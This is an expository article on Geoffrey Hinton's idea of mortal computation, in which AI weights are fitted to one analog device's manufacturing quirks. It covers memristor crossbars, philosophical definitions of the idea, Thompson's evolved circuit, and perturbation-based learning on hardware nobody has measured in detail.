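# Mortal computation: AI models bound to the hardware that runs them

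## Digital weights, analog circuits and Hinton's proposal

Mortal computation is a proposed form of machine learning that exploits the physical peculiarities of one piece of hardware. Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, introduced the term in 2022. What such a machine learns is useful only on that hardware and is lost when the hardware fails. Today's large AI models, by contrast, are sets of numbers that their owners can copy, store and run on any suitable machine. Hinton suggested that giving this up might save a great deal of energy. It would also change who can copy, steal or keep track of a model.

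### Weights

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and every connection has a strength, its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of the connection it came along, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit's output is

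y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

Most of the arithmetic in a large model is this multiplying and adding, repeated over billions of weights.

Training sets the weights, which start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. Hinton explained in a radio interview, WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), that the basic problem is deciding whether to raise or lower the strength of a given connection. The standard solution is backpropagation, which TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* describes in two passes. A forward pass sends an example through the network to produce a prediction, which the training program compares with the right answer. A backward pass then uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program shifts each weight slightly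 in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned, and the rest of the program is unchanged.

On a digital computer a weight is a short string of bits, and anyone with access to the bits can copy them perfectly. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, a philosophical paper that takes up Hinton's idea, explains why a second machine will use the copy in the same way. Every processor implements an instruction set architecture, a specification of the operations it can carry out. Programmers and their tools work to this specification, and chip makers can meet it with designs that differ in size and speed. The transistors inside two chips of the same design also differ slightly, but a digital circuit only has to tell a 0 from a 1, so small deviations don't affect the result.

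This uniformity requires high energy use and precise fabrication, Hinton writes in the abstract of his MIT lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* In return, the same model can run on physically different machines, "which makes the model immortal". According to the abstract of a later lecture, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025), a digital model can survive the total destruction of its hardware as long as its connection strengths are stored somewhere.

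Hinton often says that the copies do exactly the same thing. A physicist disputes the word "exactly" in the OhmyNews article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"). He argues that large parallel calculations often fail to match to the last bit, because machines differ in their driver versions and in how they handle floating-point numbers (the rounded form in which computers hold fractions). He is right. Adding a long list of rounded numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the word a language model chooses. But the discrepancies are tiny and do not normally make one copy a worse model than the other, so practically identical results are good enough for copying a model.

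### Multiplying and adding with a circuit

An analog computer gets its answers from a physical system that obeys the same equations as the problem. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Analog Computing?* (2024) gives the example of the tide-predicting machine that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed in the 19th century. The motion of its shafts, cranks and pulleys computed a long trigonometric expression that was slow and error-prone to work out by hand. Electronic analog computers use voltages and currents instead. The size of the voltage represents the number directly, rather than the number being encoded in bits.

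A neural network needs multiplication and addition, and two elementary laws of electricity supply them. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) sets out the scheme. Take a resistor with conductance G, the inverse of its resistance, and apply a voltage U. By Ohm's law the current through it is I = G · U. If the voltage represents an input and the conductance represents a weight, the current is their product. Now join several such resistors to one wire. Kirchhoff's current law requires the current flowing into a junction to equal the current flowing out, so the wire carries the sum of the separate currents:

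I = G₁U₁ + G₂U₂ + … + GₙUₙ.

This is the weighted sum inside the formula for a unit's output. Suppose the inputs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 volts and the conductances are 20, 5 and 40 microsiemens (a siemens is one ampere per volt). The three currents are 2, 1 and 2 microamperes, and the shared wire carries their sum, 5 microamperes.

A crossbar uses the same method to compute many weighted sums at once. It has two sets of wires that cross at right angles, with a memristor at each crossing. A memristor is a component whose resistance can be set electrically and then stays at that setting. *Running Conventional Automatic Speech Recognition on Memristor Hardware* (2025) describes how the inputs go in as voltages along the horizontal wires and each vertical wire collects one weighted sum. In the ideal case, according to *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a grid of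 N rows and M columns computes all M sums in a time that does not grow with the size of the grid. The number of memristors does grow, because each of the N × M crossings needs one.

A conductance cannot be negative, but about half the weights in a typical network are, so designers usually represent each weight by the difference between the conductances of two memristors. For example, 30 microsiemens on the positive side and 45 on the negative side make a weight of −15. Current also leaks through neighbouring devices along unintended routes called sneak paths, which corrupts both reading and writing. A transistor at every crossing suppresses the leak, but each weight then takes up two memristors and two transistors.

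Engineers tolerate this because the weights stay where the arithmetic happens. A conventional processor stores the weights in separate memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, a broad review of the field, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) regard that traffic as an increasing limit on speed and energy efficiency.

### Mismatch, noise and drift

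Ohm's law applies to a memristor's actual conductance, which is seldom exactly the value it was programmed to have. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) therefore distinguishes a device's nominal, programmed conductance from its effective conductance in use. The two differ for several reasons.

Device mismatch is the fixed difference that manufacturing leaves between components meant to be identical. For example, the same programming pulse might consistently set one memristor to 20 microsiemens and its neighbour to 22. Noise is random and varies with each read or write. Drift is the slow change of a stored conductance over time. Some of the input voltage is also lost along the wires, so devices far from the source receive less than those close to it.

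*Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) reports the size of each of these errors for one experimental component, a molecular memristor. The spread between devices is 107.2 nanosiemens, the variation between repeated writes is 31.9 nanosiemens, and the read noise ranges from 27.2 to 80.5 nanosiemens depending on the conductance. The fixed differences between devices are larger than each of the random errors in this memristor, though other types may rank differently. The researchers then trained a small image classifier, matched to a crossbar of 64 rows and 10 columns, with errors of these sizes included in the training.

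Noise, drift and mismatch affect copying differently. Noise affects the original device as much as any other. It changes each time, so training cannot cancel it and can at best find weights that tolerate it. Drift makes weights less accurate over time, even on their own device. Mismatch is the error that ties weights to one device. A learning procedure can adapt to it because it is fixed, but it differs from device to device, so the adapted weights are wrong for any other device.

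Whether a network adapts to its device depends on how it is trained. In ex-situ training, engineers train the network in software and then load the weights onto the analog device. This would keep most of the savings of analog hardware, because training happens rarely, while a model in service has to compute an answer to every query. Ulmann and colleagues estimate that answering queries can account for more than 90 per cent of total energy and cost at scale. But loading is "not a lossless operation", in the review's words. The conductances in the crossbar deviate from the intended values, and accuracy falls. Adding random errors during software training, as in the molecular-memristor work, makes the weights more tolerant of a typical device without fitting them to a particular one.

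During in-situ training, the operator applies example inputs to the actual device, measures the output currents and adjusts the conductances until the outputs are right. A memristor whose conductance is ten per cent too high needs no repair, because the measurements include its effect and the training corrects for it, either at that memristor or elsewhere in the network.

Suppose a task needs a conductance of 20 microsiemens, and the memristor on chip A always comes out 10 per cent above the requested value. In-situ training on chip A will settle on a request of about 18.2, which yields 20. If that setting is copied to chip B, where the corresponding memristor comes out 10 per cent below the request, it yields about 16.4, which is 18 per cent short. An uncorrected request for 20 would have yielded 18 on chip B, only 10 per cent short, so the setting trained on chip A does worse there than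 one fitted to neither chip. A real network contains a vast number of such deviations, in no particular pattern.

Ulmann and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot train an analog network once and copy its weights between devices, but must train or at least fine-tune it on the system that will run it. Where the weights drift, engineers must also recalibrate or retrain the network from time to time. The review calls this mortal computation, using Hinton's term. This conclusion is about analog hardware in general, and the accuracy lost by copying weights varies with the kind of device.

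### The proposal of 2022

Chip designers usually treat mismatch as a defect and spend money to reduce it. Hinton proposed leaving it in and letting learning deal with it, in a section of a paper on the Forward-Forward algorithm, a method of training without backpropagation. He presented the algorithm in an invited talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on 1 December 2022. The talk's abstract, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Hinton, 2022), covers only the algorithm, but the press took notice of the hardware proposal. Benzon (2022) quotes a report by the news site ZDNet in which Hinton tells his audience that computer scientists "really don't like" the alternative he has in mind, because it contradicts one of their founding principles.

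Hinton's argument against separating software from hardware starts with why designers made digital computers follow instructions faithfully. They assumed that the only way to get a machine to do a task was to spell out every step, which requires hardware that behaves exactly as expected. In a neural network, a learning procedure finds the weights instead, and if it can work on an irregular circuit, it can find weights that suit that circuit. In the passage that TechTalks quotes, Hinton would therefore permit "large and unknown variations in the connectivity and non-linearities" among pieces of hardware intended for the same task. Analog circuits could then run at very low power, and factories could make them cheaply because precision would no longer be necessary.

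Mortal computation gives up the ability to copy a trained model to other hardware. Kleiner quotes the 2022 paper as saying that the learned parameter values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", so the computation "dies with the hardware". Hinton calls ordinary digital weights immortal by contrast, since any other copy of the hardware can run them.

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist interviewed by TechTalks, saw an inconsistency in this proposal. A learning procedure that works on hardware whose details are unknown is itself separate from the hardware, so the old division between the two returns. He seems right about the procedure. A mortal machine's learning procedure, circuit design and training data would all remain as easy to copy as they are now. But the learned weights, which are the expensive part of a large model, would be lost with the hardware.

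Hinton argued in 2022 that huge savings in energy and fabrication cost "should be possible", and that mortal computation "may be the only option" for running a trillion-weight network on a few watts. The scheme depends, he wrote, on a learning procedure that runs efficiently in hardware whose precise details are unknown. His candidate was Forward-Forward, though he left open how well it would scale to large networks.

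Other researchers adopted the term within weeks. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (January 2023) applies it to systems in which software and hardware are no longer clearly distinct. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that such hardware is efficient because it computes directly through its natural physics, where a digital chip would emulate the same process. Those physics include any variability introduced in manufacturing. On this account, mortality is a side effect of the efficiency and has no value in itself.

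Since 2023, Hinton has presented the idea mostly as one side of a comparison with digital computation. In early May of that year he announced that he was leaving Google, partly because he had changed his mind about how humans and digital intelligence compare, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. On 25 May he gave a lecture in Cambridge titled "Two Paths to Intelligence". The abstract, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), begins with the 2022 proposal almost unchanged: abandon the separation of software and hardware, use very low-power analog computation, and accept that the knowledge dies with the machine. By then, however, he had come to think that digital computation was the stronger path, mainly because identical copies can pool what they learn.

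Hinton used the Cambridge title again for *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), a keynote to computational linguists on 10 July 2023 with more about language models. He gave another lecture, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", at MIT, at Oxford on 19 February 2024 as the *Romanes Lecture* (University of Oxford, 2024), and in Bristol on 2 June 2025. In a lecture at Queen's University, he was still describing the same trade-off, giving up immortality in return for energy efficiency and ease of fabrication, according to an unofficial summary dated 29 January (Stellar Moments, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). By the time of his MIT lecture on 26 May, his main subjects were subjective experience in AI and how people might coexist with machines more intelligent than themselves (MIT IMES, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2026).

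## What makes a computation mortal

Hinton claimed in 2022 that the weights a mortal machine has learned are useful only on that machine. Readers soon took "mortal" to mean more. On the forum LessWrong, a user called the gears to ascension (2023) described such hardware in *Hinton* as possibly "uncopyable", and a commenter asked whether Hinton had explained why uploading a mind would never work. Moving a set of weights, copying a machine and uploading a mind are different things, and one may be possible where another is not.

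### Four properties in one word

People who call a machine mortal may mean that it has any of four properties, none of which implies another. Its weights may be device-bound, meaning that they lose much of their accuracy on another device of the same design. Its weights may be unreadable, meaning that nobody can extract their values. It may be impossible to build a duplicate that behaves like the original. Or it may be impossible to simulate the machine on a digital computer.

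Suppose a small analog circuit has three resistors that deviate from their labeled values, and someone tunes its settings until it works. The settings are device-bound because they suit the next circuit off the production line less well. But an engineer can write them down, measure the three resistors, look for spares that match, and simulate the whole circuit in a spreadsheet.

Weights can be unreadable without being tied to one device. A toy maker could put the same digital model into a million dolls, each storing it in memory that only that doll's processor can access. Buyers couldn't extract the weights, but the weights would work equally well in every doll, and the maker could produce more dolls or run the model on an office computer.

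A program can survive even if its hardware can't be duplicated. If only one computer of an obsolete type survives and no factory can still make its chips, nobody can build another, but a modern computer can read its programs and imitate the old machine. Similarly, a program for a large quantum computer may be far too demanding for any ordinary computer to simulate, but it is still a list of operations that anyone can read and run on another quantum computer of the same design.

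Hinton's wording implies only that the weights are bound to the device. A large analog chip often has several of these properties to some degree, so they are easy to confuse.

### Kleiner's definition

Kleiner has tried to turn Hinton's remark into a formal definition. He thinks it is too early to say what mortal computation is, so he defines it as any computation that is not immortal. In his definition, a computation is immortal if it can be built from some class of reference computations by carrying them out in some order and passing results from one to the next. A processor's instruction set is such a class. It consists of simple operations, such as adding or comparing two numbers, and every program is a long arrangement of them.

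Taken literally, the definition covers every computation, because any computation is trivially composed of itself and one can always name a reference class with that single member. Kleiner's surrounding text rules this out by describing the reference as something that a whole class of hardware implements. With that restriction, the definition is a good one. It attributes the portability of software to a standard that many machines meet, and it explains why a crossbar trained in situ doesn't qualify. The standard operation for a memristor would be "multiply by the programmed value", but the trained weights rely on what each memristor actually does.

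In a note, Kleiner distinguishes two ways of reading Hinton, which differ over whether a mortal computation obeys all the constraints that define a Turing machine. This is Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. On the epistemic reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary Turing computation that no outside programmer knows in full. On the ontic reading, it breaks some of the constraints. Two of them are that the tape changes only when the machine writes on it and that the next step depends only on the present state. An analog memory that drifts by itself seems to break the first.

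The choice between the epistemic and ontic senses matters most for simulation. A digital computer can run a computation that is mortal only in the epistemic sense once someone has measured the original hardware well enough. If the computation is mortal in the ontic sense, no program may be able to reproduce it, however good the measurements.

Hinton's words favour the epistemic reading. He wrote of "unknown" variations, and in the abstract of his MIT lecture he asks for a learning algorithm that can use the analog properties "without having a good model of those properties". Somebody else might have a good model, or acquire one. Drift and noise don't require the ontic reading either, because a digital simulation can slowly change each stored value and draw random numbers for the noise.

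### Consciousness and the thermostat

Kleiner wanted the definition for an argument that computational functionalism counts against conscious AI. Computational functionalism, which Hilary Putnam formulated in 1967, is the view that having an experience such as pain consists in carrying out the right computation. It is usually taken to imply that the material doesn't matter, which seems to favour conscious AI. According to *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025), the same mind could run on neurons, silicon chips or something more exotic, as the same software runs on different hardware.

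Suppose pain is a computation, c*. Then every creature that can feel pain can carry out c*. Suppose also that some animal feels pain although nobody could program it, because it cannot perform the logic that an instruction set requires. (Kleiner's example is non-human animals. A person can work through a simple program with pencil and paper.) The argument then needs a premise about any system S and any immortal computation c. If S can carry out c, it can also carry out the reference computations from which c is put together:

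c ∈ C(S) ⇒ c_ref ⊂ C(S),

where C(S) stands for everything S can compute and c_ref for the reference computations. Now suppose c* were a program. The animal can carry out c*, so by the premise it could run an instruction set, which it cannot. Therefore c* is not a program. Since programmers can write a program for any Turing computation, c* is not a Turing computation, and since Kleiner takes all immortal computations to be Turing computations, c* must be mortal. Existing AI systems are programs, so Kleiner sees initial reason to think that none of them can be conscious.

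Kleiner's premise that whatever carries out a program can run an instruction set fails for a thermostat. In an old mechanical one, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a contact at 19 degrees, so the heating is on below that temperature and off otherwise. A digital thermostat follows the same rule with a few lines of code, so the rule is a program. The metal strip carries out this program but cannot run an instruction set. If we put the strip in place of the animal and the switching rule in place of pain, the same proof leads to the false conclusion that nobody can program a thermostat.

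Kleiner could reply that the strip and the chip compute the same function by different computations, since in another note he separates a computation from the mathematical function it computes. This would save the premise but make the conclusion much less interesting. An animal's pain would not be a program because it isn't made of processor instructions, and the same is true of the bending of the strip. Few functionalists ever thought pain was a program of that kind. Putnam identified it with a functional organisation, a table of states and the transitions between them, and a strip and a chip can share one. The strip's computation would also count as mortal, which is far from what Hinton meant, since factories make interchangeable strips in great numbers and nothing is lost when one breaks.

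The assumptions also rule out one of Kleiner's two readings, leaving only the ontic one. He assumes that every program is immortal, that every immortal computation is a Turing computation, and that every Turing computation can be written as a program. The three classes are therefore the same, and a mortal computation is by definition one that no Turing machine performs. Nobody has shown that Hinton's analog chips perform such computations.

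Kleiner's earlier version of the argument, in *Consciousness Requires Mortal Computation*, reverses the condition, so that any system that can carry out the reference computations can also carry out the computation in question. A computation is immortal within a class of systems if every member of the class can carry out the reference computations. This version is closer to Hinton's because it concerns where a computation can run, and the thermostat is not a counterexample to it. Kleiner argues that pain is mortal because, if it were immortal within a class, every member could feel pain, and some systems can't.

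The difficulty is choosing the class of systems used to judge whether a program is mortal. If the class includes all systems, even thermostats, almost every program is mortal, because a thermostat can't run it. If it includes only digital processors, programs are immortal, but a functionalist will accept that any processor with enough memory could feel pain if it ran the right program. Anyone who insists that some processor could not is assuming much of what the argument was meant to prove.

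Kleiner allows that an immortal computation might be able to realise a mortal one, in which case a digital machine could be conscious. Many philosophers of computation have moved away from treating the mind as software that is independent of its hardware. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes a shift over two decades to mechanistic computationalism, which ties computation to the organised mechanisms of the brain and rejects a sharp divide between software and hardware. But this view doesn't make a mind mortal in Hinton's sense, because the same kind of mechanism can occur in many brains.

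### A machine with a life to lose

*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) begins with Hinton's point that the software is inseparable from the hardware. It then uses Friston's free energy principle to build a theory of machines that work to stay in existence. That effort is central to its account of mortal computation but absent from Hinton's.

According to this principle, anything that lasts has a boundary, and it lasts by keeping that boundary in the states typical of its kind. The boundary is called a Markov blanket. It consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Given the state of the boundary, inside and outside are statistically independent. A fish on dry land has sensory states that are very improbable for a fish. The improbability of a boundary state m is −log p(m), which the theory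 calls surprisal. A creature can't calculate it directly, but it can reduce a quantity that is never smaller, the variational free energy F:

F ≥ −log p(m).

It can do so by improving its picture of the world or by acting, for instance by flopping back into the water.

Ororbia and Friston call a computer mortal if and only if it meets five conditions. It has a boundary of this kind, with an internal structure that models its surroundings. It needs certain vital states to persist, and it acts to secure the resources they require. It keeps those states within bounds, as a body does its temperature. It draws inferences, learns, and selects its own structure, each on a slower timescale than the last, and all three processes reduce free energy. Its designers develop the software and hardware together, so that the hardware can physically carry out these processes. The simplest mortal computers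 react when a vital state goes out of range. More advanced ones anticipate the deviation, and the most advanced repair and reproduce themselves.

Ororbia and Friston put several existing machines in this family. One is the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, an electromechanical device that tried one combination of switch settings after another until its variables returned to range, and that could adapt to damage. Another is a dish of acidic solution in which iron threads grew between electrodes while current flowed and dissolved when the current stopped. They also include xenobots, tiny self-healing machines that are made of frog cells and can live for months if they have nutrients.

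The wider sense of mortal computation requires self-maintenance and a body to maintain, which Hinton's does not. Ororbia and Friston use a memristor crossbar to illustrate hardware for a mortal program, but a bare crossbar doesn't regulate anything or look for resources, so it satisfies Hinton's definition and fails theirs. A thermostat also fails theirs, even though it has a sensor, a comparison with a set point and a switch, the same parts as their basic regulating unit. They class it with things that persist passively. It controls the room's temperature, but its own survival doesn't depend on keeping the room warm.

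The five conditions also don't imply device-bound weights. For example, they don't require that the switch settings of one homeostat fail in another. Ororbia and Friston say that one organisation can take many physical forms, that someone can simulate mortal computation by solving its equations, and that the most advanced mortal computers would replicate themselves. A machine could therefore be mortal in their sense and still be easy to copy.

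They also believe that mortality may be necessary for artificial general intelligence, because the general intelligences we know are organisms that die if things go wrong. This is weak evidence, since those organisms share many other features, including an evolutionary history, and we can't tell from the comparison which shared features matter.

Neither sense is confined to living things. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has defended biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, partly by citing features such as mortal computation and self-maintenance. In the commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind, and that engineers may find self-maintenance useful in AI systems too.

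### A brain and an evolved circuit

The human brain is the model for both senses. Its connection strengths suit its own wiring, and no two brains have neurons that correspond one to one, so it isn't clear what it would mean to load one person's strengths into another's head. No existing instrument can read out all the strengths in a living human brain, and nobody can build a duplicate. Whether a computer could simulate a brain is an open question, but the brain is mortal in Hinton's sense either way.

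The mismatch in an analog chip's memristors is fixed, so training can adapt to it once. According to *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026), living tissue consumes and rebuilds its own material as it computes, whereas silicon and copper hardly change over years of use. The brain must therefore keep adjusting to its changing hardware. The brain fits Ororbia and Friston's account very well, but is a weaker fit for Hinton's picture of weights tuned to fixed irregularities.

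The best-known artificial example of a circuit fitted to its own hardware predates the term by 25 years. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small logic cells a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. He wanted a circuit that would distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had 100 cells in a corner of the chip and no clock to time the tones. Many people thought the task impossible because the cells react within nanoseconds and the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer.

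Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to design the circuit. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits each. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played the tones and scored the output. It then bred a new generation from the better strings, with some random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible error.

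Only 32 of the 100 cells affected how well the circuit worked. Some of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers had designed the cells for digital logic, but the evolved circuit used them as analog amplifiers.

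Thompson worried that such a circuit would fail on another chip of the same type, so he first loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously fittest circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect there. Performance was perfect again after 100 more generations, about a fortieth of the original effort. In later tests the circuit also performed worse on a second chip, and a computer simulation never reproduced its behaviour.

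The 1,800 bits are as easy to read and copy as any file, but what they do depends on the silicon. Kleiner's definition handles this case well, because the reference computations are the logic functions in the chip's documentation and the circuit is not an arrangement of them. But the modest loss shows that being device-bound is a matter of degree, which a definition with only two categories cannot express.

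How strongly the bits were bound to the hardware depended on the training as well as on the chip. The circuit worked across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved and made errors outside it. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only designs that worked on all of them would score well. If this worked, the resulting analog circuit would still exploit the physics of silicon but would no longer depend on one particular chip.

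### Digital models that resemble mortal ones

Memristors keep their settings without power, but their weights are mortal in Hinton's sense because a saved copy would do badly on another device. An appendix to *On Occlusions in Video Action Detection* (2024), a paper on recognising actions in video, instead explains the word as applying to networks that stay in memory only while the hardware has power. An ordinary computer's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a model held only there would be lost. But while the machine is running, anyone with access can save the weights and use them elsewhere, so the model isn't mortal in Hinton's sense.

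The same appendix describes an idea closer to Hinton's. The researchers imagine a compact "embedding", comparable to the DNA in a fertilised cell. A computer would make many copies of it in its own memory, as a fertilised cell multiplies to form an animal's organs, and the copies would form a network whose structure suits that computer's hardware. The embedding would be as easy to copy as any file, but the resulting network might be useful only on the computer where it formed.

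Encryption is a more deceptive case, because it can tie a model to one chip without making the computation mortal. A manufacturer can encrypt a model so that only one chip holds the key. The file is useless on any other chip, and if the chip burns and no other copy exists, the model is gone. The file exactly fits Hinton's phrase about values that are useful only for one specific piece of hardware. But before the chip computes anything, it decrypts the file into ordinary weights that would run on any suitable processor, so anyone with the short key could make the model portable. Weights trained in situ on an analog chip have no such key. To convert them for a second chip, someone would have to find out how a vast number of components deviate on both chips. Locking the model is also the manufacturer's choice, which it can undo at any time if it keeps an unencrypted copy.

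A third kind of chip has fixed weights built into its wiring and can run only one model. The idea is older than electronics. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) says that for the makers of the first computers, "the program was the machine". Charles Babbage intended his difference machine only to compute polynomials, and weavers usually threaded a Jacquard loom once because rethreading it was so expensive. The software of such a machine is inseparable from its hardware. Hinton introduces mortal computation in these terms, and so do Ororbia and Friston.

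But a factory can make any number of hard-wired chips from one set of drawings, and the drawings would still contain the weights if every chip were destroyed. So a computation isn't mortal just because its software can't be separated from its hardware. In Hinton's machines, learning fits the weights to accidental manufacturing deviations that appear in no drawing. Copies of a hard-wired analog chip would also each make slightly different errors, but their weights wouldn't be fitted to those errors. Kleiner's later definition has the thermostat problem here too. The hard-wired chip can't run an instruction set, so on his premise it isn't carrying out the same computation as a processor running the same model, even if their answers match word for word.

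### An atom-for-atom duplicate

If someone could copy a trained analog chip atom for atom, including every defect and stored conductance, the weights would work on the copy. No one would need to read the weights or understand how the chip used its irregularities. What the chip had learned would survive even if the original were destroyed.

Strictly, Hinton's statement that the values are useful only for one specific piece of hardware would be false of this chip. They would still be device-bound, because they would do as badly as before on every other chip from the factory. The copying machine moves the weights by reproducing the chip's irregularities as well. Hinton's idea combines two claims, that the weights fit one device and that they die with it, and the first can be true without the second once someone can duplicate the device.

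The answer is different under Kleiner's later definition, which concerns what a computation is made of. The number of devices that perform it is irrelevant, so the duplicated chip's computation stays mortal even though it has survived the loss of a chip. If the original were a mortal computer in Ororbia and Friston's sense, there would now be two, each with its own boundary to maintain.

The two chips would soon differ. Noise would affect each chip differently starting with the first read, their conductances would slowly drift apart, and any further training on the chips would fit each one to its own changing components.

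Nobody can build a machine that copies a chip atom by atom, but moving a model to another chip wouldn't require that much precision. Neural networks tolerate small errors in their weights, and matching a component more closely than its own noise level would gain little. Each component's response would only need to match closely enough for the model to stay accurate on the new chip. A factory that could do this for every chip would make no mortal chips, but it would be paying for the precision that Hinton hoped to do without.

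## Learning on hardware whose properties are unknown

Hinton's proposal depends on a learning procedure that can find good weights on a circuit nobody has measured in detail. Backpropagation can't do this by itself, because it needs a description of the hardware, and errors in that description spoil the training. Other procedures replace some or all of the description with measurements on the device, but so far they have worked only on small networks and easy tasks.

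### Why backpropagation needs an accurate model

Take two units in a row. The first turns an input x into h = f(w₁x), and the second turns h into the output y = g(w₂h). If the target is t and the error is E = (y − t)², the chain rule gives the effect of the first weight on the error as

dE/dw₁ = 2(y − t) · g′(w₂h) · w₂ · f′(w₁x) · x,

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of the two units' responses. In software every factor is available, because the program that runs the backward pass also specified the forward pass. On an analog chip, an engineer can measure x and y directly. But the slopes depend on components that differ from chip to chip, and the effective value of w₂ differs from the programmed one. Nobody can differentiate a real physical system analytically, as Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, point out. One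 can only differentiate a mathematical model of it.

Suppose a device with a single weight w outputs 0.8w, but a model of the device incorrectly gives its output as w. If the target is 1, training on the model ends at w = 1, where the modeled error is zero but the real device outputs 0.8.

In a deep network, small errors in a model of the hardware grow from layer to layer. Wright and colleagues give the example of a device that computes 2x^1.1 and a model that computes 2.01x^1.1. The model is off by 0.5 per cent after one application, 3 per cent after five and about 30 per cent after twenty. They consider the errors that build up during training even more damaging, because training takes 100,000 steps or more and each step starts from the slightly wrong result of the one before.

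The test used an optical network that sorted spoken vowels into seven classes. A computer encoded the data and the trainable settings in the spectrum of a laser pulse, sent the pulse through a crystal that doubles the frequency of light, and measured the spectrum that came out. The result of each pass became the input to the next, for five passes, and the network had about 250 physical parameters. The digital model of this apparatus was very accurate and reproduced its noise. Yet settings trained entirely on the model reached at most about 40 per cent accuracy on the real apparatus.

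Feedback alignment removes part of the requirement by replacing w₂ with fixed random numbers in the backward pass. According to *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, a review of the field by Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), the method still requires the slope of each unit's response and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. One extension works with a rough substitute for the slope, as long as it correlates with the true slope.

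### Perturbation

The most direct way to find a slope is to nudge a weight and see what happens to the error. Return to the device that puts out 0.8 times w, with a target of 1, and suppose the learner doesn't know the gain of 0.8. At w = 1 the output is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.04. At w = 1.01 the output is 0.808 and the squared error is 0.036864. The estimated slope is therefore

(0.036864 − 0.04) / 0.01 ≈ −0.31,

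close to the true value of −0.32. The minus sign means that raising w reduces the error, so the learner raises w and measures again. Learning settles at w = 1.25, where the output is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. (If every nudge goes upwards by exactly 0.01, it stops slightly short, at 1.245. Smaller nudges bring the end point closer to 1.25.)

The final weight of 1.25 is 1 divided by the gain of 0.8, so it encodes the gain even though the learning procedure never calculated it. Perturbation therefore produces device-bound weights when gains differ between devices. The operator has to be able to change the weights and measure the error, but doesn't need to know anything about the device.

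The measurement has to be precise. In the example, the nudge changed the error by about 0.003, and noise of that size would hide the slope. A larger nudge gives a clearer signal but a less accurate estimate, because it averages the slope over a wider range.

The number of measurements is a bigger problem. If the operator nudges the weights one at a time, a network with a million weights needs a million measurements, plus one for comparison, for each update. Backpropagation gets the slopes for all the weights from one forward and one backward pass.

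A quicker scheme nudges every weight at once, each randomly up or down. The operator measures the change in the total error and multiplies it by each weight's nudge to estimate the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Each weight then moves a little further in the direction of its nudge if the error fell, or the other way if it rose. For any single weight, the effects of all the other nudges are noise, which averages out over many repetitions. More weights mean more noise, so the number of repetitions needed for accurate slopes grows in proportion to the number of weights.

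Node perturbation reduces the number of repetitions by perturbing the total input to each unit instead of each weight. A layer that connects n units to n others has n² weights but only n total inputs, so the repetitions grow with the square root of the number of weights. But the hardware has to store each layer's inputs and do extra multiplications to convert the result into weight changes. The advantage can also disappear in convolutional networks, which apply a small set of weights all over an image and so can have more units than weights. The first layer of one such network has 480 weights and 37,632 units.

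Many researchers concluded from this arithmetic that perturbation could never train large networks. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues, 2025) challenges that conclusion with simulations of networks of different sizes, some with more than a million weights. The networks learned to classify Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The time needed to estimate the slopes accurately grew with network size, as the theory predicts. But the time needed to reach 80 per cent accuracy varied less than tenfold, while the number of weights varied more than a thousandfold. The networks didn't need accurate slopes, because a step in almost any direction that lowers the error makes some progress. For one of the networks, perturbation eventually matched the 91.6 per cent accuracy that backpropagation achieved.

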